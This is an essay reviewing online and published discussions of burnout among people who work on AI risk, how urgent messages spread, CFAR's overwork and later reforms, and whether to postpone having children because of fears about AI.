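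RedMan saw this as a feature of activism in general. He cited Smucker's book *Hegemony How-To*, which discusses activists' wish to be "hardcore" and the need to turn it into something productive. He expected this wish to appear wherever people work more from conviction than for money, especially if leaders appeal to their emotions. He compared such people to working dogs, which will find something to do if nobody gives them a job, probably something their owners won't like. In reply, Kaj Sotala quoted a story, possibly a fable, from Nick Cooney's *Change of Heart*. A speaker asks young environmentalists whether they would go to jail or die for the environment, and they cheer. They go quiet when he asks if they would cut their hair and put on a suit.

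The story suggests that people will readily make sacrifices that suit their self-image, whether or not they are useful. Salamon partly defended the silent crowd because clothes and hair affect how people later see themselves, and the crowd may have been protecting themselves from being absorbed into corporate life. If RedMan is right, people in AI safety should be more willing to work conspicuously long hours than to do dull work that nobody notices. Burnout should also be about as common among animal welfare campaigners, which a larger survey like Greenberg's could check.

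Laura B asked whether AI had much to do with the burnout. She understood that this crowd was prone to depression and that many in it neglected to look after themselves, and she wondered if they would have run themselves down whatever they worked on. She suggested that AI might just be an excuse to skip effortful and unpleasant upkeep. Salamon answered that a number of people had told her their trouble began after they became worried about AI, and that she had experienced it too, "for many long years". She granted that AI could still be an excuse. These accounts are only modest evidence against Laura B's suggestion, because people are not very reliable about what they were like five years ago.

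Salamon's earlier explanation was that taking AI risk seriously can undermine people's reasons for doing ordinary things. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, she compares this to losing a childhood religion. Getting out of bed is worthwhile whether or not Jehovah exists, but a person whose reasons for getting up all depended on Jehovah has to work out new ones. People who come to believe that the future may be unrecognisable likewise need new reasons for rest, honesty and friendship. She thought CFAR's workshops sometimes made this harder. Participants would arrive saying they knew some pastime wasn't rational but they liked it anyway. This attitude protected them from letting one goal take over the others. The workshops encouraged them to make their goals more consistent, and some lost that protection. If this explanation is right, the trouble should start when a person comes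 to believe in the danger, even if they are a student with no job in the field and no bad manager.

A researcher could test several of these explanations by tracking applicants to AI safety fellowships, both those accepted and those narrowly rejected, from before the fellowships start. The two groups would have similar beliefs and temperaments but different working conditions. If only the accepted applicants got worse, that would support Pace's explanation. If both groups got worse while similar students with no interest in AI did not, the worry itself would be the likelier cause. If both groups were already doing badly when they applied, that would support Laura B's explanation. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, and several could be true of the same person. Someone might join because they are frightened, work late because it makes them feel virtuous, and have a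 manager who is too busy with the emergency to tell them to go home.

### The section Salamon cut

Salamon drafted a section on why so many causes seem urgent to so many people, but cut it from the essay because she was less sure of it and couldn't tell how relevant it was. She posted it as a comment instead, and Pace told her that she had cut the part most useful to him.

Salamon thinks claims of emergency spread in a similar way to internet chain letters, which promise good things to anyone who passes them on. A message that says "fight this now, even if it costs you some leisure and annoys your friends" also includes a reason to pass it on. Her former housemate Steve Rayhawk once started with chain letters when he tried to explain memetics, the study of how ideas spread by getting people to copy them, to a Jehovah's Witness at the door. When Salamon looked at less filtered parts of Twitter,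 or asked Lyft drivers what was going on in the world, she heard about many emergencies, mostly unrelated to AI.

A small difference in how often people pass on messages is enough for urgent ones to far outnumber calm ones, even if both are equally likely to be true. Suppose that 100 people receive an urgent message and 100 receive a calm one. On average, each recipient of the urgent message passes it on to 1.2 new people, and each recipient of the calm one to 0.8. After ten rounds, about 620 people are receiving the urgent message and about 11 the calm one. Someone who joins at that point will find that 98% of the messages going round are urgent, up from half at the start.

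Salamon adds that hurried people check less, so a bad argument can survive if it keeps people from stopping to think. She cites no study, but says she had heard that rushing people is a classic trick of con artists and that research finds most biases get worse under time pressure. The numbers above don't depend on this claim, since urgent messages would spread more even if everyone checked urgent and non-urgent messages equally well. If hurried people do check less, false alarms will also last longer.

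Salamon says that none of this makes any particular alarm false. If true and false alarms spread equally well, hearing the same alarm from ten friends who are all repeating it tells you almost nothing new, but it doesn't make the alarm less likely to be true. To judge whether an alarm about AI is true, you need evidence about what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them. Reassuring messages can also spread more easily because people may enjoy hearing that they don't have to do anything.

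Salamon therefore recommends caution, especially about messages that ask people to burn themselves out in ways that spread the message or benefit the people behind it. She suggests treating "X is an emergency, and you must do Y" a bit more like a request for money. "X is in a bad way" is always at least as likely to be true as "X is in a bad way, and you should wear yourself out doing Y about it." She told Buck Shlegeris that organisations have a motive to convince staff and potential hires of their story about what will help, because believers work hard and stay loyal.

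She also suggests slowing down to think before accepting claims of urgency, or at least checking some of them afterwards if you had to act fast. This would be bad advice for someone who smells smoke, but when a claim asks for years of sacrifice, a weekend spent checking it is a small delay.

### The appeal of forced moves

Messages about emergencies also spread because people like them. In a later review, Pace wrote that the essay had made him start to notice that he was drawn to situations where every move is forced, even when they weren't worth it. In a fire, he just does whatever he can to put it out. He feels no uncertainty or awkwardness, the trade-offs are easy, and he doesn't have to take responsibility for everything else. The essay and its cut section also led him to lower his estimate of how many real emergencies there are, "even when everyone around me is screaming".

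Rodriguez said she felt a kind of high when she first came to believe in existential risks, because she had learned something important that few people were taking seriously and had a chance to work on it. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that this was common. Greenberg wasn't surprised, since special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive whatever the subject and can also give people meaning and a community. The therapists also said that some people later slip into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to slow down.

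### Alarm that lasts for years

The commenter Noosphere89 thought that evolution had left people badly equipped for long emergencies. The fight-or-flight response, which readies the body to attack or run, is useful for dangers that last days at most, and AI risk may last years or decades. In the conditions in which humans evolved, he argued, people were either dead or more or less recovered within days. Valentine Smith replied that this was "a parameter" and not really a problem. People also evolved to travel on foot, but to visit a friend across the country they walk to the computer and buy a plane ticket. Smith thought people needed a comparable invention for long emergencies, as language and mathematics had been for thinking, and that nobody had yet come up with a good enough one. Noosphere89 was less hopeful, because he expected evolved instincts to prevail over such inventions in most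 cases.

Sotala questioned the history, arguing that a famine, a rival faction's rise to power within the tribe, or a period when many members were sick or wounded could last much longer than a few days. Noosphere89 partly conceded, agreeing that big brains are well suited to tribal politics. Sotala's examples also support Smith. People probably got through famines by rationing, moving and making alliances, and a racing heart would have helped little with these. If so, humans have long had ways of dealing with slow dangers, and the mistake is to respond to them as if they were fast.

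Smith went further and said that anyone who freaks out for a longer period either hasn't fully absorbed the situation or is projecting an immediate threat onto something that probably isn't one. This seems too strong. A person waiting a week for a biopsy result may understand the situation perfectly and still lie awake. More plausibly, the alarm has stopped being useful, which is roughly Greenberg's view. He describes constant vigilance as preparation for drastic action, and says that vigilance that never ends harms the body, including the digestion. He also explains why cognitive behavioural therapy's standard exercise of weighing the evidence for and against a worrying thought can fail with clients worried about AI risk. They have usually done that at length already and concluded that things really are bad.

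Raemon offered a test for a permanent state of emergency that doesn't rely on how anyone feels. He quoted Ben Hoffman's essay *Sabbath Hard and Go Home*, which treats trouble keeping the strict Jewish Sabbath as a warning sign. To keep it, you need to live within walking distance of your community, have enough slack to prepare a day ahead, and be able to afford a day without work. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath when lives are at stake. But if keeping it seems impossibly hard, or you try and end up breaking it every week, Hoffman says you should consider that you may be in a permanent state of emergency, and that you are not doing okay.

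The test doesn't show why someone fails it. A parent with two jobs would fail for lack of money, and someone in AI safety might fail out of fear or because of a bad manager. Someone determined to overwork could also argue that AI puts lives at stake every Saturday. But someone who needs the exception every week for years is in a long emergency, which by Salamon's first principle is a reason to live more normally.

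### CFAR's own emergency

CFAR would have failed Hoffman's test for years. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, published in December 2025, Salamon wrote of the organisation's work from 2012 to 2020, "I was scared about AI risk, all the time." Many of the staff worked 60 hours a week or more, and their social lives in the community became distorted. She tried to take an interest in the people at the workshops, but she was also there to make progress on AI. Guests seemed most worth her attention if they might do good safety work, give money or spread the group's way of thinking. People who were good at making things or did research in unfamiliar ways might have broadened the staff's horizons, but she was "too tired to really see or care".

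Salamon compares the staff to a touring band, often exhausted but obliged to go on with the show, and thinks the work left scars on many of them and on their working relationships. Staff also used CFAR's psychological techniques to help colleagues push themselves harder for the project, and she now considers some of that unwholesome. In the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, she said that some of the people she had harmed felt their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept their jobs at CFAR, MIRI or a similar place, and were afraid of losing jobs that most people would have quit because of the pain or difficulty. The bad working conditions Pace describes and the fear of AI Salamon describes are hard to separate here, because the fear kept people in those conditions.

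Salamon's main change of mind in 2020 has since become a rule for CFAR: "No large costs without a feedback loop grounded in earned knowledge and caring." CFAR should make the lives of its staff and volunteers better, or at least no worse, and they should be able to see this in the short and medium term. Nobody should make large sacrifices for the sake of unseen effects on a future after powerful AI. One-off experiments that hurt are fine, as long as CFAR learns from them and doesn't come to depend on people getting hurt. Instructors now work very part-time, partly so that their whole income and sense of purpose aren't at risk when they ask whether CFAR should close.

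Salamon's main reason for the rule is that people learn more from their own mistakes than from other people's. A chess player who tries moves that look good to them will find out why they were wrong, but they will learn less from losing with moves a friend recommended. She also worries that guests who get used to doing odd things with their minds because someone promises a distant benefit will be easier for a cult leader to exploit later. An organisation that follows the rule may have to pass up work that would help with AI, if that work is hard on the people doing it and shows no results until very late. Salamon accepts this for CFAR, which no longer justifies its work by its effect on AI risk. A safety laboratory would find the rule much harder to adopt.

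Some former colleagues doubted that CFAR should run workshops again, although most of the people Salamon heard from were in favour. The strongest public objection came from Duncan Sabien, who worked there from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of that time. He wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. His concern was how participants were cared for, not overwork. He said some staff had agendas, often unstated, that could come ahead of a participant's interests, though this hadn't seemed to him to be a problem for at least 95% of participants. Salamon disagreed, saying she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told participants about any agenda that affected them. She said her mistakes concerned how the community as a whole thought and talked.

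Sabien also said he wouldn't put much weight on the people involved saying they had changed. Outsiders can't easily judge from the thread whether he is right, since he felt unable to give details. Salamon reported that she felt relaxed around the guests at the first new workshop, in November 2025, and that one instructor told her he liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. She says that if CFAR can't live up to the rule, she will either work out how it can or close it.

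## Postponing love and children because of AI

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* Salamon also objects to people putting off romance and children because they think AI risk requires it. She thinks that when people set aside their deepest personal goals, it "messes up their access to caring and consciousness in general", though she calls this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. She cites a tweet by Divia, who feared a "super central sign error" deep in a person's psychology, as if a plus had turned into a minus early in a long calculation.

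The argument from capacities doesn't settle whether to postpone having children, because a baby doesn't obviously add to a parent's capacities. For the first few years a parent has less sleep, less money and much less slack, so someone who cared only about capacities might well wait. Salamon's claim here is about motivation: a person who has given up on a family may keep their skills and free evenings but stop wanting anything very much, including to prevent a disaster.

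Salamon wrote that she was "actively not excited" about people postponing love and children because of AI. Justis, who copy-edited her draft, didn't know what that meant and suggested "worried", but she kept her wording. She explained that she feels less hopeful about the AI risk movement when people shelve these goals, because the movement seems to be eating its seedcorn. She also worries about the people themselves.

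### Belief in belief

Salamon explained in the comments how the damage might happen. She thinks many people have only "belief in belief" about AI safety work, meaning that they feel they should believe some project helps, often because people around them do, but don't really expect it to. Fear of the future rests on a simpler argument, so it more easily reaches what she calls "the animal", the part of a person that feels and acts.

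Even a sincere belief may not affect what a person wants. A friend of Salamon's interviewed people about sex. Presumably they all knew that birth control prevents pregnancy, but the friend came away thinking that only some people understand this at a gut level, and that this affects what kinds of sex they want.

Someone in their late thirties who plans to have children "after the Singularity", once superhuman AI has transformed the world, is describing a delay. But if the animal part of them doesn't believe in the Singularity, or in the work the delay is supposed to make possible, it registers only that there will be no children. Salamon is most suspicious of such plans when the person is near the end of their fertile years and when everyone in their circle says the same thing.

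Her main evidence is her own case. Around 2016 she really wanted to try for a child, but decided that she probably shouldn't, given short timelines and what she thought she could contribute. She questioned her gut feelings with every technique she knew and consulted people with relevant insight, and it seemed that she should wait. A few years later, most of those people still thought it had worked. Yet after a while she fell into "a sort of bleached out depression", in which it was hard to care about anything and easier to go through the motions of trying. She thinks the decision partly caused this.

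One case can't show how often this happens, and even here the cause is uncertain, since in those years Salamon was also constantly frightened about AI and helping to run an overworked organisation. It is more informative that she checked and was still wrong. She taught techniques for this sort of thing, asked for second opinions and got reassuring answers, so other people who say they have made peace with waiting may be wrong too. This also makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who believes it can discount reports of feeling fine. A researcher could compare people who put off children because of AI with people who put them off for a career or for lack of money. If giving up a deep goal causes the harm, both groups should suffer it.

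Rob Bensinger said her account moved him towards her view on children, and he offered two other explanations. The animal may care less about the distant future than the philosopher does, or a bargain that rules out children before 45 may be unable to satisfy the drive to have them. If the problem is belief in belief, someone who truly expects a good future after AI could wait without harm, but on Bensinger's explanations waiting might harm even that person. Bensinger felt no loss at not having children, and death from AI was as real to him as death from a gunshot, so people differ in what affects the animal.

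### One world or two

Bensinger made what he called a pedantic point, that wanting a family is already a reason to care about AI risk. He said parents who hope to send their children to college should save money and also look for ways to lower the risk that AI kills the children first. His main objection was to treating AI and daily life as separate "magisteria", Stephen Jay Gould's word for the domains of science and religion. He did not object to people finding love or starting families. Half the blog posts he read seemed cut off from ordinary life, and the other half from the part of his own life that would come during and after the invention of this technology. He wanted more writing that covered both dentist appointments and Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures around a star that capture its energy).

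He also thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite of Salamon's advice. In his view, they ask too little of themselves and could do great things if they used their time more purposefully. They aren't fragile, they don't have to sort out all their personal problems first, and harder work might even improve their lives. He granted that people in EA more often did too much than too little.

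Salamon agreed that there is only one world, since children need somewhere habitable to grow up. But she said that if people talk and feel as though there were several, that is a real part of how they live. Telling them that safety work protects their future children won't do much if, deep down, they don't expect the work to succeed. She also agreed that people underestimate themselves and too rarely try hard or scary things, but suspected that these are often the same people who burn themselves out. If so, the same person may need both encouragement to try such things and a warning about burnout.

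Bensinger wanted Salamon to say where the right balance lies, instead of only pushing people away from overwork. She answered that she didn't have a balance point in mind, and compared her view to the anarchist saying that the means are the ends. Her answer fits her distrust of weighing consequences without a good understanding of the situation, but it doesn't much help a 39-year-old who has to decide this year whether to have children.

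She was also uneasy about why people liked the essay. She guessed that many had upvoted it to take a stand against burnout, and admitted she might have encouraged this without noticing. She didn't want a rallying cry, because readers seeking the truth can't learn anything from one. She said "Don't burn people out" is arguably a sacred value, which makes it hard to argue about openly, and she asked for ideas on how to do so. Bensinger's objection was the sort of reply she was hoping for. It got the second-highest score in the thread, though it also praised the essay, opening with "I love this post a lot."

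### The college bill

A commenter with the username "cat from /dev/null" put the dispute into a formula:

U = aUa + bUb

Ua is how well things go after superintelligence and Ub is how well they go before it, both scaled to similar sizes. The weights a and b are how much a person cares about each, and cat thinks nobody's weights can be argued with. Salamon says that some things people seem to do for Ub, such as keeping up their interests, are very useful for Ua. Bensinger says that work on Ua is very useful for Ub, but cat doubts this because of how much a given amount of effort achieves.

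A top American college costs about $50,000 a year more than a state college, or $200,000 more over four years. Cat guessed conservatively that the top college is 10% better. Many people would be thrilled to lower the existential risk from AI by 10% for $200,000, and cat thought the comparison would still favour college if the numbers were off by a couple of orders of magnitude.

Suppose that $200,000 of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. Parents who care only about their own child would do much better to spend that money on college, since a noticeably better education is worth more to the child than a one-in-a-million better chance of survival. But the safety work gives everyone else's children the same extra chance. If ten million families each gave $2,000 and the money went equally far, the risk would fall by ten percentage points, which is a bargain for each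 family. So Bensinger can be right that the goals overlap, even though this gives a single family little reason to act alone.

Bensinger's answer was mainly about goals. He argued that parents want their children to have long, happy lives, and that nearly all the variation in how long and how happy now depends on AI. Cat had accused him of wanting social pressure on people to appear to care far more about a than b, and had predicted that a successful safety project would look more like very different people cooperating for mutual benefit than "a cadre of self-sacrificing idealists". Bensinger replied that letting AI kill you is the self-sacrificing option, and that the sacrifice gains almost nothing. He added that he did not object to the essay's concrete advice.

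Zack Davis thought it "undignified" to pretend that life after powerful AI isn't a separate realm. He said that the forces that hold the present world together won't last, and that the college example is really about delaying the change, since nobody should assume that an advanced civilisation will have colleges, or even people. Bensinger answered that the world can change abruptly without our having to think differently about life before and after the change. He accepted that colleges may well disappear, but said we shouldn't picture a future where only vast things happen and nobody has personal plans. That seems right. Davis's doubt is a stronger objection to waiting until after the Singularity to have children, because someone who waits is betting both that they will survive and that people will still raise families.

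Nikola Jurkovic's *Mourning a life without AI* (2025) shows how that bet can look to someone who takes both possibilities seriously. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one and now thinks he probably won't. If AI goes well, he could perhaps have that family life in a simulation, but it wouldn't feel like what he wanted. He also thinks it would be wrong to create children who can suffer and keep them in a copy of today's worse world.

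### The children's side

In a comment that nobody in the thread answered, Sherrinford noted that Salamon and the others discussed children only as their parents' "reproductive goals", to be weighed against saving humanity. Nobody had asked whether short timelines that you can't influence should affect the decision to have children. Some readers expected very powerful AI within about eight years and thought it would probably go badly. To Sherrinford, the talk of animals sounded a bit like telling these readers to have children anyway because their hormones made them want to.

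Julia Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, asks whether having children now is fair to them. She thinks a reasonably happy life cut short is better than never being born, and that most children seem to have a pretty good time from the age of about one. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. That is reassuring, but it is limited evidence because they were answering their own mother. One commenter on Jurkovic's essay, who thinks all procreation is wrong, said that a child born to parents who expected an early end would feel that someone had played a cruel joke on them. Another commenter would have wanted to be born even if their parents had known their child would die at ten.

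If Wise is right, short timelines give little reason to avoid having a child for the child's sake, but they may still matter to the parents. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* pointed out that the hard part of parenting comes first and the rewards grow. Suppose each of the first three years is as bad for the parents as each of the next fifteen is good. After eighteen years they are twelve good years ahead, but if everyone dies after three, they are three behind. They should then expect to be worse off on average only if they think the early disaster is more than 80% likely. This calculation leaves out the fear of being unable to protect the child, which another of Jurkovic's commenters gave as a reason to wait.

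Much of the disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A commenter called Nina told Jurkovic that he could raise a family but didn't want to. She put the risk that AI would kill his family within twenty years at well under 1%, while he thought it more likely than not that everyone would be dead by then. She added that even by his estimate, he had some chance of seeing children grow up.

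Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks that doom is very likely but still says people should have children. He argues that normal life is generally worth living. A normal future might happen, people who aren't ready for one feel the stress now, and living as if there were no tomorrow stops being fun after a month or so. He recalls that the RAND employees who planned for nuclear war didn't pay into their retirement accounts. He agrees with Wise that a short life is better for a child than none. He adds that having children gives parents hope and takes up less useful time than people fear, because nobody can do creative work all day.

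Mowshowitz makes a possible exception for people uniquely placed to help with AI, but says he has very few names in mind and "yours is not one of them". In 2016 Salamon had better grounds than most for thinking she was one of these people. If she is right about what followed, the exception is risky even for them, because they may lose the motivation that made their work valuable. Mowshowitz is also less worried than Bensinger about separate realms, where people cut the danger off from the rest of their thinking and live as if it didn't exist. He says many people do this and that there are much worse options.

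Good figures on how many people put off families because of AI are hard to find. UNFPA, the United Nations' sexual and reproductive health agency, surveyed more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and reported in 2026 that money and housing kept them from finding partners and having children. AI may add to the worry about money, as the Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026) argues. The few thousand people Salamon has in mind would barely show up in a worldwide survey. One EA Forum writer, in *My kids won't be workers*, expects to have children only after very powerful AI arrives, wants to see its effects first, and expects to be in their 30s by then. Salamon's worry applies less to someone with that much time left to have children.

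The fear has spread well beyond Salamon's circle. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, who works on AI's effects on jobs, read such warnings on the way home from her children's school and stopped abruptly in the street. Kinder already knew the subject professionally, but said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother", which is roughly what Salamon means by a belief reaching the animal.

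### Good, normal human things

Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) compares ethical rules to design patterns, the standard solutions that programmers reuse to keep large software manageable. She thinks rules such as "tell the truth" and "don't drink and drive" do the same for human affairs, where people who calculate consequences directly often get the opposite of what they intended. She lists a few rules that already help people think sanely about AI, including that people should often do "good, normal human things" while caring about AI risk. For this rule, she links to a quotation from C. S. Lewis and to her 2022 essay.

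Salamon says a good set of such rules lets people take in all the obvious facts and care about everything worth caring about. This is close to what Bensinger asked for in 2022. A parent who follows the rule can read about extinction and still plan a birthday party. In a footnote, she says that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's new book is compatible with the rule, so she feels better about recommending it to relatives, who are less likely to be devastated by it.

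She also describes "anti-caring", where the part of a person that makes plans starts to attack some of the things they care about. Her example is an AI safety advocate who decides to tolerate some risk of totalitarianism and gradually finds it harder to value freedom at all. Anti-caring would describe equally well what she thinks happened to her after 2016, and it is easier to follow than Divia's sign error.

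By Salamon's own standard, though, the rule still needs testing. She says people come to trust an ethical rule by following or breaking it and noticing how they feel about the results later. The results of drunk driving can arrive the same night, but someone who gives up on having children because of AI may need ten years to find out how that affected them. After several years, Salamon's friends were still telling her that the choice had worked.
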